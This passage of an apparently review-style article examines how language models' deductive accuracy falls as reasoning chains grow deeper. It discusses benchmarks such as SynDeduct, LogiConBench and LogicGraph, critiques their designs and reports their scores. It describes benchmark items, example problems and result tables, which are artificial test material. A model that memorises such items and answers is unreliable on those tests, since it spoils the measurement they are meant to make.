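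The set of problems also changes from hop to hop, because only problems with long solutions have a fifth hop. The researchers kept a hop if it had more than 20% as many samples as the first. Longer problems may be harder from the start, for example because their wording is more complicated. A curve for long problems alone would show whether the decline remains.

The number of supplied steps made little difference. Going from one step to five changed the scores by between −2.6 and +7.5 points. Rewording the supplied steps also had small effects.

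### Synthetic problems

To test longer chains, Pandey and colleagues built SynDeduct, a dataset of random networks of additions and subtractions. A problem gives a few starting values, such as Masako = 8 and Nalca = 2, followed by dozens of statements such as "Certain is the sum of Nalca and Masako". The model has to find one value, and most of the statements are irrelevant to it. The dataset has 120 problems for each number of hops from 1 to 12. The researchers scored only the final answer and accepted anything within 5 per cent of the correct value.

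| Percentage correct | Hop 1 | Hop 6 | Hop 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.9 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 | 24.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 20.8 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 54.2 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.7 | 26.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.7 | 33.8 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7 | 68.3 | 60.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 73.9 | 64.9 | 33.3 |

All eight models declined, as on GSM8K, but for some of them the number of supplied steps mattered far more than it had there. Qwen2.5-Math 72B fell from 79.7 per cent with one supplied step to 20.3 per cent with twelve, a larger drop than it had across the hops. This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that the number of hops remained the main source of error. They suggest that long problems may have brought some models close to their length limits.

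Some failures had little to do with deduction. In the paper's sample reply, the model repeats invented values dozens of times, then correctly calculates the answer as −32, but writes "−3" on the final answer line.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Pandey and colleagues also asked whether later training affects the decay. They studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, by comparing Qwen2.5-Math with the general-purpose Qwen2.5. To study distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, they used two models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

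Accuracy decayed less with depth for Qwen2.5-Math than for its general-purpose counterpart at both sizes and on both datasets, but the Math model was not always more accurate. On SynDeduct, the reported decay was 0.021 for the 7-billion-parameter Math model and 0.043 for the general-purpose model, yet the Math model started 34 points lower and stayed behind at every hop. Its accuracy fell less because it was low from the start. The 72-billion-parameter Math model is better evidence that math specialization helps. It started 12 points behind, overtook the general-purpose model at the fifth hop and was 22 points ahead at the twelfth.

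These differences cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the Math models also had extra training on mathematical text and the general-purpose models had also been through some reinforcement learning.

The researchers report that distillation lowered consistency and worsened decay on both datasets. On GSM8K, the decay rose from 0.06 to 0.20 for the 7B model and from 0.20 to 0.25 for the 70B model, while their first-hop scores fell by less than two points. But on SynDeduct, the distilled 7B model scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math 7B at every hop, which contradicts the researchers' summary. The test may also put distilled models at a disadvantage, because they normally reason at length before giving a solution, but here their reply already begins with solution steps.

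Other studies have found similar weaknesses in distilled models. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) used only tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each task separately. Accuracy dropped on most datasets when a prompt combined several of these tasks, and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026), a distilled model scored 65 per cent on one-step calculations and 27.5 per cent on three-step ones. Qwen3 fell from 95.5 to 68 per cent without its reasoning mode, but only from 96 to 93 per cent with it.

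Reinforcement learning may help more when the training problems are deep. *h1* (2025) describes training on chains of GSM8K problems, where a number in one problem depends on an earlier answer. The trained models could solve problems that needed deeper calculations. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on deep logic problems kept 40 per cent accuracy at depth 28. Only one of six much larger models matched it without that training, and every model's accuracy still declined with depth.

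The choice of problems can affect the measured decay as much as the training does. In each DeduCE experiment, the researchers kept only the problems that passed the checks for every model in the comparison, so the problem set depended on which models were compared. The reported decay for the same Qwen2.5-Math 7B model on GSM8K was 0.056, 0.061 and 0.119 in three experiments. That spread is slightly larger than either GSM8K difference that the researchers attribute to reinforcement learning.

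### Was memorisation hiding the decline?

On the original GSM8K problems, every model scored 1 at every hop. The checks almost guarantee this score, because they kept a problem only if the model had solved it, and the reference values came from the model's own solution. Pandey and colleagues instead conclude that the models had memorised the problems and that this masked the decay.

Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of solving any problem, original or altered. If researchers keep only the original problems that the model solved, it will score 100 per cent on those and about 90 per cent on the altered versions. This gap would appear even if the model had memorised nothing.

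The altered problems can also be harder. James's yearly total rises from 624 to 4,253,184, and multiplying large numbers is harder for a model whether or not it has seen the problem before. Some altered problems make little sense, such as one with 97 days in a week. A fairer test would use new numbers of similar size and include original problems that the models had failed.

Only 165 of the 1,000 sampled problems passed the checks for all six models. Llama 3 70B failed to convert about 30 per cent into the required form, and a wrong answer from any one model disqualified a problem. The remaining problems are probably easier than average, so the decline on typical problems could be steeper.

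Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report better evidence of memorisation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math 7B, before chat training, reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model reproduced the rest of any problem on a newer benchmark.

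This might help to explain why Qwen2.5-Math 7B had a flat curve on the altered GSM8K problems. These problems kept the original wording and order of steps, so the model could have remembered the method even though it could not have remembered the new answers. Pandey and colleagues found that models tend to reproduce the reasoning of the original solution. The curve was not flat on problems with no familiar solution. The same model scored only 21 per cent at the first hop on SynDeduct, and Wu and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models declined over longer random calculations. However, SynDeduct also differs from GSM8K in format and contains many irrelevant statements, so memorisation is only one possible explanation.

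*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested whether recalling answers explains why models seem to need written steps less on familiar problems. Three models answered GSM8K problems, and versions of them with different names and numbers, with and without written reasoning. If the models had been recalling answers, the benefit of writing out the steps should have changed on the new versions, but the paper found no sign of this. This is evidence against memorised answers, though the models may still have memorised methods.

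### Arithmetic or deduction?

Pandey and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes and reported that calculation errors were the most common. Their figures support this for the three smaller models. They also sorted the problems into five groups by accuracy, and in four of these groups, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math 72B misunderstood the question more often than they made calculation errors. For instance, Phi-4 left out the 32 mailings a week when it calculated James's total.

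GPT-4o's labels are not always reliable, either. In one altered problem, a village of 33 people has two vampires, and each vampire turns 95 more people into vampires every night. Qwen2.5-Math 72B followed the steps of the original solution and got 18,432 vampires. GPT-4o marked this as a logical error because the village had too few people, although the altered numbers made the answer absurd.

A more direct way to separate arithmetic from deduction is to let a program do the sums. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, varied the size of the numbers and the number of operations independently. Models either wrote out their reasoning or wrote a program in Lean, a language that a computer can run. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes and used 100 problems for each combination:

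| Percentage correct | 2 operations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | | | | | |
| 3-digit numbers, written reasoning | 99 | 97 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| 6-digit numbers, written reasoning | 73 | 58 | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| 6-digit numbers, Lean program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 92 |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | | | | | |
| 3-digit numbers, written reasoning | 99 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
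| 6-digit numbers, written reasoning | 95 | 94 | 88 | 86 | 76 |
| 6-digit numbers, Lean program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 |

With six-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell by 52 points as problems went from two operations to six when the model did the arithmetic itself, but by only 8 points when it wrote a program to do it. To write a correct program, the model still had to work out which quantities to combine and in what order, so most of the decline came from calculation. A much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, did struggle with the structure of the problems. After training on Lean programs, its accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent with two operations to 44 per cent with four, even though almost all its programs ran.

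In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) removed the need to plan by giving 15 models a list of operations to carry out. Average accuracy fell from 63 per cent with 5 steps to 20 per cent with 95. Part of this decline came from missing answers, as the share of replies with a readable answer fell by 25 points. Models did about 35 points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. They also had trouble keeping track of earlier results, with accuracy 24 points lower when a step could use values from up to seven steps back than when it used only the most recent ones.

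A correct number does not guarantee a correct step, so DedCons can also overestimate how well a model reasons. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems and checked which quantities they used at each step. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of these solutions had no arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities or left out necessary ones. A check on values alone can miss a wrong quantity if it happens to equal the right one.

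### Step-by-step scores for newer models

Among these studies of newer models, *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to DeduCE's hop-by-hop scoring. It splits 967 questions into four steps each, mixing facts and arithmetic. In one question, the steps are to find the writer of the play *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), his country (Ireland), the number of three-member committees that can be formed from seven people (35), and the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

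When they wrote out their reasoning, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each scored 92 to 96 per cent on the first three steps but 78 to 80 per cent on the fourth. The models received the correct answers to the earlier steps, so accumulated errors did not cause the drop. When they relied on their own earlier answers and did not write out their reasoning, the average error rate at the fourth step was only 4.7 percentage points higher.

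Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a bottleneck in later reasoning, but the fourth step may be harder wherever it appears because it often combines earlier answers with a new and obscure fact. Scores are also flat over the first three steps, which is evidence against a steady decline with depth. Putting the same kind of question at different positions would separate the effect of position from that of difficulty.

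Arithmetic cannot fully explain why accuracy declines with depth, because newer models also decline on problems that contain no arithmetic. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on true-or-false logic problems. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate up to depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 up to depth 12 but was close to chance by depth 22. The prompts also grew longer with depth, which may explain some of the decline.

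## Chains of up to 128 steps, and premises that contradict each other

Chains of if–then rules about nonsense names involve no arithmetic or world knowledge, so they isolate the effect of depth better than word problems do. Islam and colleagues gave sixteen models chains of up to 128 rules, and eleven of them scored 100 per cent at the full length. The same models did far worse when one premise contradicted another, even though the chain had only five steps and the contradiction came two steps in. Islam and colleagues conclude that long chains are not the main cause of failure. But the right answer to every question about a consistent chain was "True", so a perfect score does not show that a model followed the chain.

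### Three tests

All sixteen models have openly available weights and ran on two consumer graphics cards. Seven are instruction-tuned, here meaning that they answer directly in at most 128 tokens. The other nine are reasoning-tuned and were allowed 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to work through the problem. Every prompt listed the rules, a starting fact and a question to be answered with True, False or Indeterminate.

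1. *Chain length.* The prompt has a single chain of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 rules, and the question is whether the last statement is true. The right answer is "True".
2. *Distractors.* The chain has four rules, and the prompt adds between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules about other names. The right answer is again "True".
3. *Contradiction.* The chain has five rules, from X0 to X5, and the prompt adds at least one irrelevant rule and the premise that X2 is false. X2 follows from the starting fact in two steps, so the premises conflict. The expected answer to "Is X5 true?" is "Indeterminate".

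The false premise concerns X2 rather than X5 so that a model cannot find the conflict by matching words in the question. It appears before the chain in half the trials and after it in the rest.

Each condition had 20 trials, or 40 in the contradiction test, and every model received the same prompts. Islam and colleagues started with the smallest number of rules and stopped testing a model once it scored below 95 per cent, except for two instruction-tuned models with 24 and 27 billion parameters, which they tested in every condition. The other fourteen models all failed the first version of the contradiction test, so their scores on that test come only from prompts with a single irrelevant rule. The researchers excluded trials from the score if the reply reached the length limit or if the prompt and reply did not fit in the model's context window.

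### The scores

All seven instruction-tuned models scored 100 per cent on 128-step chains. The reasoning-tuned models varied more:

| Reasoning-tuned model | 128-step chains | Contradictory premises |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 100% (18 valid trials) | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 7.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, short context | 100% (3 valid trials) | 71.4% (7 valid trials) |
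| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, long context | 95% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 95% | 67.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 95% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 85% | 52.5% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 70% | 72.5% |

Adding irrelevant rules moderately lowered some models' scores. Nine of the sixteen models never scored below 95 per cent, even with 128 irrelevant rules. The lowest score was 65 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1 14B with 64 irrelevant rules.

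When the premises contradicted each other, none of the five smaller instruction-tuned models gave the expected answer in any of its 40 trials. The two larger ones, with 320 trials each, gave it once in total. Among the reasoning-tuned models, the position of the false premise sometimes made a large difference. R1-distilled Llama 8B scored 90 per cent when the false premise came after the chain and 55 per cent when it came before. Three other small models also did better when it came after, but two of the larger ones did better when it came before.

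### A program that always answers "True"

A program that always answered "True" would score 100 per cent on the first two tests and zero on the third. Four of the seven instruction-tuned models came very close to these scores. The other three (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Granite 3.3 8B) sometimes gave a different answer when there were many distractors. They were therefore not always answering "True", but this does not show that they followed the chains. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they would need balanced answer labels to separate reasoning from answer preferences.

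The length limit is another reason for doubt. An instruction-tuned model with 128 tokens could not have written out a chain of 128 nonsense names, so it must have answered without listing the steps. This is possible because rules can be merged. "If X0 then X1" and "if X1 then X2" combine into "if X0 then X2", and merging neighbouring pairs reduces 128 rules to one in seven rounds, so the chain needs every rule but not 128 steps in sequence. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) counts 42 minimal proofs for a five-rule chain when a reasoner may merge rules, and no step appears in all of them.

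There is little sign, though, that models learn to do this at such lengths. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small models on proofs of up to six steps. Models with enough layers were nearly as accurate when answering directly as when writing out their reasoning, but they still needed written steps for proofs deeper than those in training.

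The chains also allow shortcuts. Islam and colleagues' examples list the rules in order, and the paper does not mention shuffling them, so the name in the question is the last one in the last rule. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two models without reasoning training on chains of up to 1,536 links. All four were nearly perfect when the links appeared in order, but their accuracy fell at large depths when the links were shuffled.

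The instruction-tuned models' scores are therefore weak evidence that depth doesn't impair their performance. The contradiction test doesn't measure the effect of depth either, because the conflict is always two steps from the starting fact. Comparing this test with the 128-step chains can't isolate that effect, since the two also differ in task and correct answer.

### Did the reasoning-tuned models notice the contradiction?

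The reasoning-tuned models' results are harder to explain by answer preferences. All nine answered "True" at least 95 per cent of the time when a prompt had a consistent four-rule chain and one irrelevant rule, but six of them answered "Indeterminate" more than half the time when it had a five-rule chain, one irrelevant rule and a false premise. A fixed preference for one word could not produce both results.

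Merely offering models an option to abstain can lead them to choose it. In the 2025 paper *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, replacing the option "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" barely changed how often models chose it. But the models tested on the chains here rarely chose "Indeterminate" for the consistent chains, where it was also an option.

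A general readiness to abstain probably does not explain the gap between the two groups of models either. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning training makes models worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness when a question lacks necessary information.

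The models may have reacted to the words "is false" without deriving X2. Islam and colleagues did not test any consistent prompts that contained an "is false" statement, such as one about a name outside the chain.

### The right answer when premises conflict

Answering "Indeterminate" when premises conflict is only one possible convention. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so both X5 and its negation follow. Islam and colleagues recognise this and treat "Indeterminate" as a label for abstaining, but they never told the models to use it when premises conflict. A model could detect the conflict and still answer "True" because the chain leads to X5.

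Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, counted "False" as the right answer to every question with contradictory premises, so a program that always answered "False" would have got them all right. GPT-4o answered 56 per cent of the 800 questions correctly. A wrong answer does not prove that the model missed the contradiction, because GPT-4o often wrote that the premises conflicted and then drew the ordinary conclusion anyway. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 likewise discussed a conflict in its working and then gave an answer that did not mention it.

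In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) asked models whether all the conditions in a set could hold together. They paired each inconsistent set with a consistent one that differed by a small edit, and gave credit only if a model judged both correctly. A program that calls every set consistent gets half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs. In the simpler version of the test, each condition links two statements, as "if A then B" does. GPT-5 still did well with up to 50 statements, while Claude Opus 4 came to call almost every set consistent.

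When each condition involved three statements, GPT-5 got 79 per cent of pairs right on problems with 25 statements and 35 per cent on problems with 50, although only about a fifth of its runs finished at the larger size. These problems can require searching through many combinations of truth values. The contradiction in Islam and colleagues' test takes just two inferences to find, so search difficulty cannot explain why models failed it.

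### Errors after 128 steps

The right answer for a consistent chain was always "True", so a model could lose marks only by giving another answer or no readable answer. The reasoning-tuned models' errors therefore show that they were not just answering "True" by default. R1-distilled Llama 8B, the weakest model on 128-step chains, also tied for best on contradictory premises.

If the model's errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a score of 70 per cent after 128 steps would mean an accuracy per step of 0.70^(1/128), or 99.7 per cent. Its expected score after 64 steps would then be 84 per cent. The stopping rule implies that the model scored at least 95 per cent after 64 steps, which would happen about 14 per cent of the time at that constant accuracy. Later steps may therefore have been harder, but 20 trials are too few to be sure. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025)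 reports that models' accuracy per step does change over long tasks, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

Excluding truncated replies probably inflates some models' scores, since a model that has lost its place in the chain may well write more. If truncated replies counted as failures, gpt-oss 20B would fall from 100 to 90 per cent at 128 steps, and the short-context Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 100 to 15 per cent. These lower figures measure how often a model answers correctly within its length limit, not how well it reasons when it finishes.

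Rameshkumar and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1's working on 20 large branching graphs for which it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, the model had overlooked a link that was in the prompt. Its later steps were often sound, but they followed the wrong branch. This suggests one way that long inferences fail, since a model that overlooked one rule in a 128-step chain would conclude that the last statement did not follow.

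### Long inferences with balanced answers

The right answer in Rameshkumar and colleagues' test was always "yes", so they required the full path and gave no credit for "yes" alone. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* instead uses equal numbers of provable and unprovable statements. For each even depth from 0 to 22, it has 100 sets of shuffled rules and facts. Each set comes in two versions that differ in one fact, which makes the statement provable in one version and unprovable in the other.

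When the test balances provable and unprovable statements, accuracy clearly falls with depth. GPT-5.5, the best of eight models released between February and April 2026, scored 67 per cent at depth 20, where chance is 50. Most of the others were close to chance beyond depth 10. Their errors leaned towards "unprovable", the opposite of a habit of answering "True". At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements and correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones. Its balanced score is about 47 per cent, but it would score at most 3 per cent on a test with only provable statements and 91 per cent on one with only unprovable statements.

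Even for correct rejections, the reasoning was often unsound. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at depth 22, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

To separate depth from prompt length, the researchers ran a second experiment on four open-weight models in which the prompt stayed the same and only the depth of the question changed:

| Depth | Accuracy, prompt grows with depth | Accuracy, prompt length fixed |
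|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 86% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |
| 8 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 68% |

Accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10 even with the same prompt. The long prompt also lowered accuracy at depth 0, where the model only had to look up a fact.

Many rules in these problems have several premises, so the problems branch instead of forming simple chains. A typical problem has 95 rules at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22. The depth-10 problems have fewer rules than Islam and colleagues' longest chains, yet the four models averaged only 70 per cent. Balanced answers may be one reason, but the shuffled rules, the branching and the replies that ran out of tokens may also have contributed.

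### Building a balanced version

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, offer a simple design for a balanced set of chains. They shuffled five rules and asked whether one letter implied another. The chain was intact in half of the problems, and in the other half one rule led to a different letter and broke it. Small models trained without written steps failed to learn the task unless they could exploit biases in how the problems were generated.

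A test with equal numbers of each answer can still contain clues to the right one. In Vompa and Tammet's randomly generated problems, the number of times a prompt mentioned the queried statement had a correlation of 0.43 with the right answer. Adding pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers reduced the correlation to 0.08.

For the contradiction test, a researcher could make four versions of each chain and tell the model what each answer means. Here Y and Z are names outside the chain that do not follow from the starting fact:

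| Rule leading to X2 | Last rule | Added premise | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If X1 then X2 | If X4 then X5 | Y is false | True |
| If X1 then X2 | If X4 then not X5 | Y is false | False |
| If X1 then X2 | If X4 then X5 | X2 is false | The premises conflict |
| If Z then X2 | If X4 then X5 | X2 is false | X5 is undetermined |

The last two versions both state that X2 is false, but only one is contradictory, so a model could not identify the contradiction from that premise alone. Some irrelevant rules would also need to contain "not", or a model could use that word to guess the answer "False". A program that always gave the same answer would get a quarter of the questions right but never all four versions of a chain.

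The chain could then grow to 128 shuffled rules, with the false premise placed 2, 8, 32 or 128 steps from the starting fact. This would measure how contradiction detection changes with depth, which Islam and colleagues' design cannot do. The experiment would also need more than 20 trials per condition, since a perfect score on 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 84 per cent.

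## Recent models on branching networks of statements

Most reasoning branches rather than running in a straight chain, because a conclusion may need several premises together and may be reached in more than one way. *LogiConBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on small branching networks. The leading models of 2025 could usually tell whether a given set of truth values was contradictory, but the best of them, GPT-5, listed every consistent set in only 34 per cent of problems. Most of that gap arises because a complete list requires many more judgments. Two later benchmarks also suggest that scores depend on how much a model has to combine at once as well as on depth.

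### Older datasets have become too easy

Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, both released in 2025, scored above 95 per cent on BeliefBank, EntailmentBank and several newer consistency datasets, including Set-SNLI, which tests whether a group of sentences can all be true together. Scores this high leave almost no room for a measurable decline with depth. Earlier depth curves on EntailmentBank, such as Llama 2's, therefore provide little evidence about newer models.

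### How LogiConBench builds a problem

A program grows a network of statements and works out the right answers from the links between them:

1. It starts with a simple statement, p, and adds "not p", "p and q" and "p or q", where q is another simple statement.
2. It records how each new statement relates to the old one. For example, "p and q" implies p, p implies "p or q", and p contradicts "not p".
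3. It expands the new statements in the same way, so the network can grow indefinitely.
4. It picks two to five statements that lie within six links of each other and finds a short route that joins them.
5. It tries truth values along this route and keeps every combination that obeys all the links.
6. It rewrites the formulas in equivalent forms and turns them into English sentences with randomly chosen words.

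An assignment marks each chosen statement true or false, so five statements have 32 possible assignments. The program keeps a problem only if at least one assignment is consistent and at least one is inconsistent.

In everyday words, one example from *LogiConBench* has these three statements:

- A: The kettle is hot or the lamp is off.
- B: The kettle is hot.
- C: The door is shut and the kettle is not hot.

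B implies A, and C contradicts B. If B is true, A must therefore be true and C false. If B is false, A depends only on the lamp and C only on the door, so each can be true or false. Five of the eight assignments are consistent:

| A | B | C | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | no, C contradicts B |
| true | true | false | yes |
| true | false | true | yes |
| true | false | false | yes |
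| false | true | true | no, B implies A and C contradicts B |
| false | true | false | no, B implies A |
| false | false | true | yes |
| false | false | false | yes |

The paper's solution to this example mistakenly accepts the assignment false, true, false, which breaks the link from B to A, and rejects true, false, false, which breaks no link. The mistake may affect only the printed example, not the dataset.

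### Judging one assignment and listing them all

Chen and colleagues used the problems for two main tasks. In the judging task, the model receives one assignment and decides whether it leads to a contradiction. Half of the assignments are consistent, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. In the listing task, the model must list every consistent assignment and scores only if the list is exactly right.

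The published abstract repeats the two headline figures, 95 and 34 per cent, from the version submitted for review, which also gives detailed scores. GPT-5 did best when the prompt included three solved examples with their reasoning:

| GPT-5 | 2 statements | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible assignments | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Judging one assignment | 93.2% | 92.4% | 93.0% | 89.7% |
| Judging all of them, if errors were independent | 75% | 53% | 31% | 3% |
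| Listing all consistent assignments | 41.3% | 50.5% | 29.9% | 15.5% |

The 34 per cent is the average of the last row. The third row shows the result expected if GPT-5 judged every possible assignment separately, with the accuracy in the second row. Its average is 41 per cent, so most of the gap between judging and listing would exist even if listing required no new kind of reasoning. The comparison is rough because the mix of consistent and inconsistent assignments differs between the tasks. GPT-5 did much worse than this calculation predicts on two statements and better on five.

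Chen and colleagues summarise the judging scores of the four leading models as 85 to 95 per cent. That range fits GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast well, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 57 to 63 per cent when the prompt had no examples. Some weaker models strongly favoured one answer. With five statements and no examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged 95.1 per cent of the consistent assignments correctly but only 2.4 per cent of the inconsistent ones. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the opposite answer, judging 34.1 per cent of the consistent assignments and 93.8 per cent of the inconsistent ones correctly.

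GPT-5's lists failed mostly because they were incomplete. On five statements, 93 per cent of the assignments it listed were consistent according to the dataset, but it found only 63 per cent of all the consistent ones. A perfect reasoner would show the same pattern if the dataset counted some impossible assignments as consistent, which the labelling method could allow. Consider "the kettle is hot", "the kettle is hot and the lamp is on" and "the kettle is hot and the lamp is off". Each of the longer statements implies the first, so calling all three true satisfies both links, yet the lamp can't be both on and off. Chen and colleagues do not describe a check that would catch such a case.

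### Are the low listing scores about logic?

Some of the listing scores are too low to be explained by poor reasoning alone. With two statements, either two or three of the four assignments are consistent, so guessing one assignment at random would give an F1 score of at least 0.33 on average. The reasoning model o3-mini scored less than 0.09, although nearly all its replies had the required format. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.1, although it judged single assignments correctly about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues note that models sometimes gave symbols from their intermediate reasoning as the final answer, which may partly explain the low scores.

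The researchers also trained small models on 1,000 solved listing problems. Llama 3 8B then averaged 18 per cent, well above the 12 per cent that Grok 4 Fast scored with the best prompt. Of the 14 models in the main test, only GPT-5 scored higher than the trained Llama. The researchers stress that the trained models remained far behind the leaders. But Llama probably learned what a complete answer should look like, since so little training is unlikely to have raised an 8-billion-parameter model's logical ability above that of almost all the models in the main test.

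GPT-5's average also depended on wording. It was 29 to 34 per cent on the original sentences and 18 per cent after GPT-4o rewrote them in more natural English. Chen and colleagues, however, describe large models as showing almost no drop. The rewriting may have changed the logic of some sentences, which would make their stored answers wrong.

### More statements or longer paths?

The number of statements in these problems does not measure the depth of inference. Two statements have only four possible assignments of true and false, even if they are six links apart. Five statements that each link directly to a sixth have 32 assignments, though any two of the five are only two links apart. The fall in GPT-5's score from three statements to five therefore cannot show that longer inferences are harder.

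Chen and colleagues tested path length separately by selecting the 1,000 problems with the shortest paths. On these, GPT-5's average on the listing task rose from 34 to 58 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast's from 12 to 31 per cent. On the 1,000 problems with the shortest sentences, GPT-5 stayed at 34 per cent. Path length therefore seems to affect performance more than sentence length does.

On the short-path problems, GPT-5's F1 score also didn't decline as the number of statements grew. It was 0.82 for two statements, 1.00 for three, 0.91 for four and 1.00 for five. This would suggest that extra statements do little harm when the paths between them are short. However, Llama 3.1 8B had a perfect score on the short-path problems with two statements, well above GPT-5's 0.82, which casts some doubt on these figures. The researchers also compare short paths only with the full set, so they don't show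 how performance changes with each added link.

### Finding several proofs of one conclusion

In *LogicGraph* (February 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models a set of premises and a conclusion, asked for as many separate proofs as possible, and reported the results by depth. In one example, the conclusion is that Emma can enter a vault. She can use a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort, and each route depends on its own combination of premises.

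The program builds each problem backwards from its conclusion. It chooses a form of argument, such as modus ponens, and adds premises that would support the conclusion. It repeats this for the new premises, then returns to an intermediate conclusion and adds another way of reaching it. The 900 problems have an average depth of 6 and between 2 and 19 proofs each. To mark an answer, a language model translates each step into a formula, and a theorem prover checks whether the step follows. The results matched human judgments on 95 per cent of proofs.

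As proofs became deeper, models found a valid proof less often, and a smaller share of the proofs they offered was valid. Performance declined less sharply for reasoning models than for general-purpose ones. The share of possible proofs that models found often began to fall at shallower depths than the other two measures, and fell faster.

The split between reasoning and general-purpose models is not entirely reliable, because Wu and colleagues put gpt-oss-120B, the larger sibling of a model that other researchers class as reasoning-tuned, in the general group. Comparing versions of the same model with and without a thinking mode avoids this problem:

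| Average over all depths | Found a valid proof | Proofs offered that were valid | Possible proofs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 29.6% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| with thinking | 91.2% | 76.9% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 61.0% | 52.0% | 16.5% |
| with thinking | 88.0% | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 36.1% | 12.9% |
| with thinking | 61.7% | 47.8% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 90.1% | 59.6% |

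Thinking helped all three models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained much less than the others. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, almost always found at least one proof but missed about 40 per cent of the proofs.

Gemini 3 Pro and o3 both found a valid proof more often when a problem had more proofs. Gemini's success rate was 93 per cent on problems with two to four proofs and 97 per cent on those with eight or more, while o3's rose from 54 to 66 per cent. The share of available proofs that Gemini found fell from 70 to 48 per cent, because there were more to find. The number of proofs had almost no correlation with depth (0.06), so depth is unlikely to explain these differences.

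Most of the mistakes were in the deductions, not in understanding the premises. Models often drew conclusions that did not follow, or cited premises that were relevant but insufficient. Wu and colleagues suggest that when models could not find a valid route, they invented an intermediate statement to complete the proof.

### Expert rules for judging medical trials

Artificial problems leave open whether models have similar trouble with rules that people actually use. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested this in September 2026 with a standard method for deciding how far to trust a clinical trial. The method comes from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and has three levels:

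1. The assessor answers 22 questions about the trial. Some apply only after certain earlier answers. If nobody knew who had received which treatment, for example, there is no need to ask whether that knowledge changed anyone's care.
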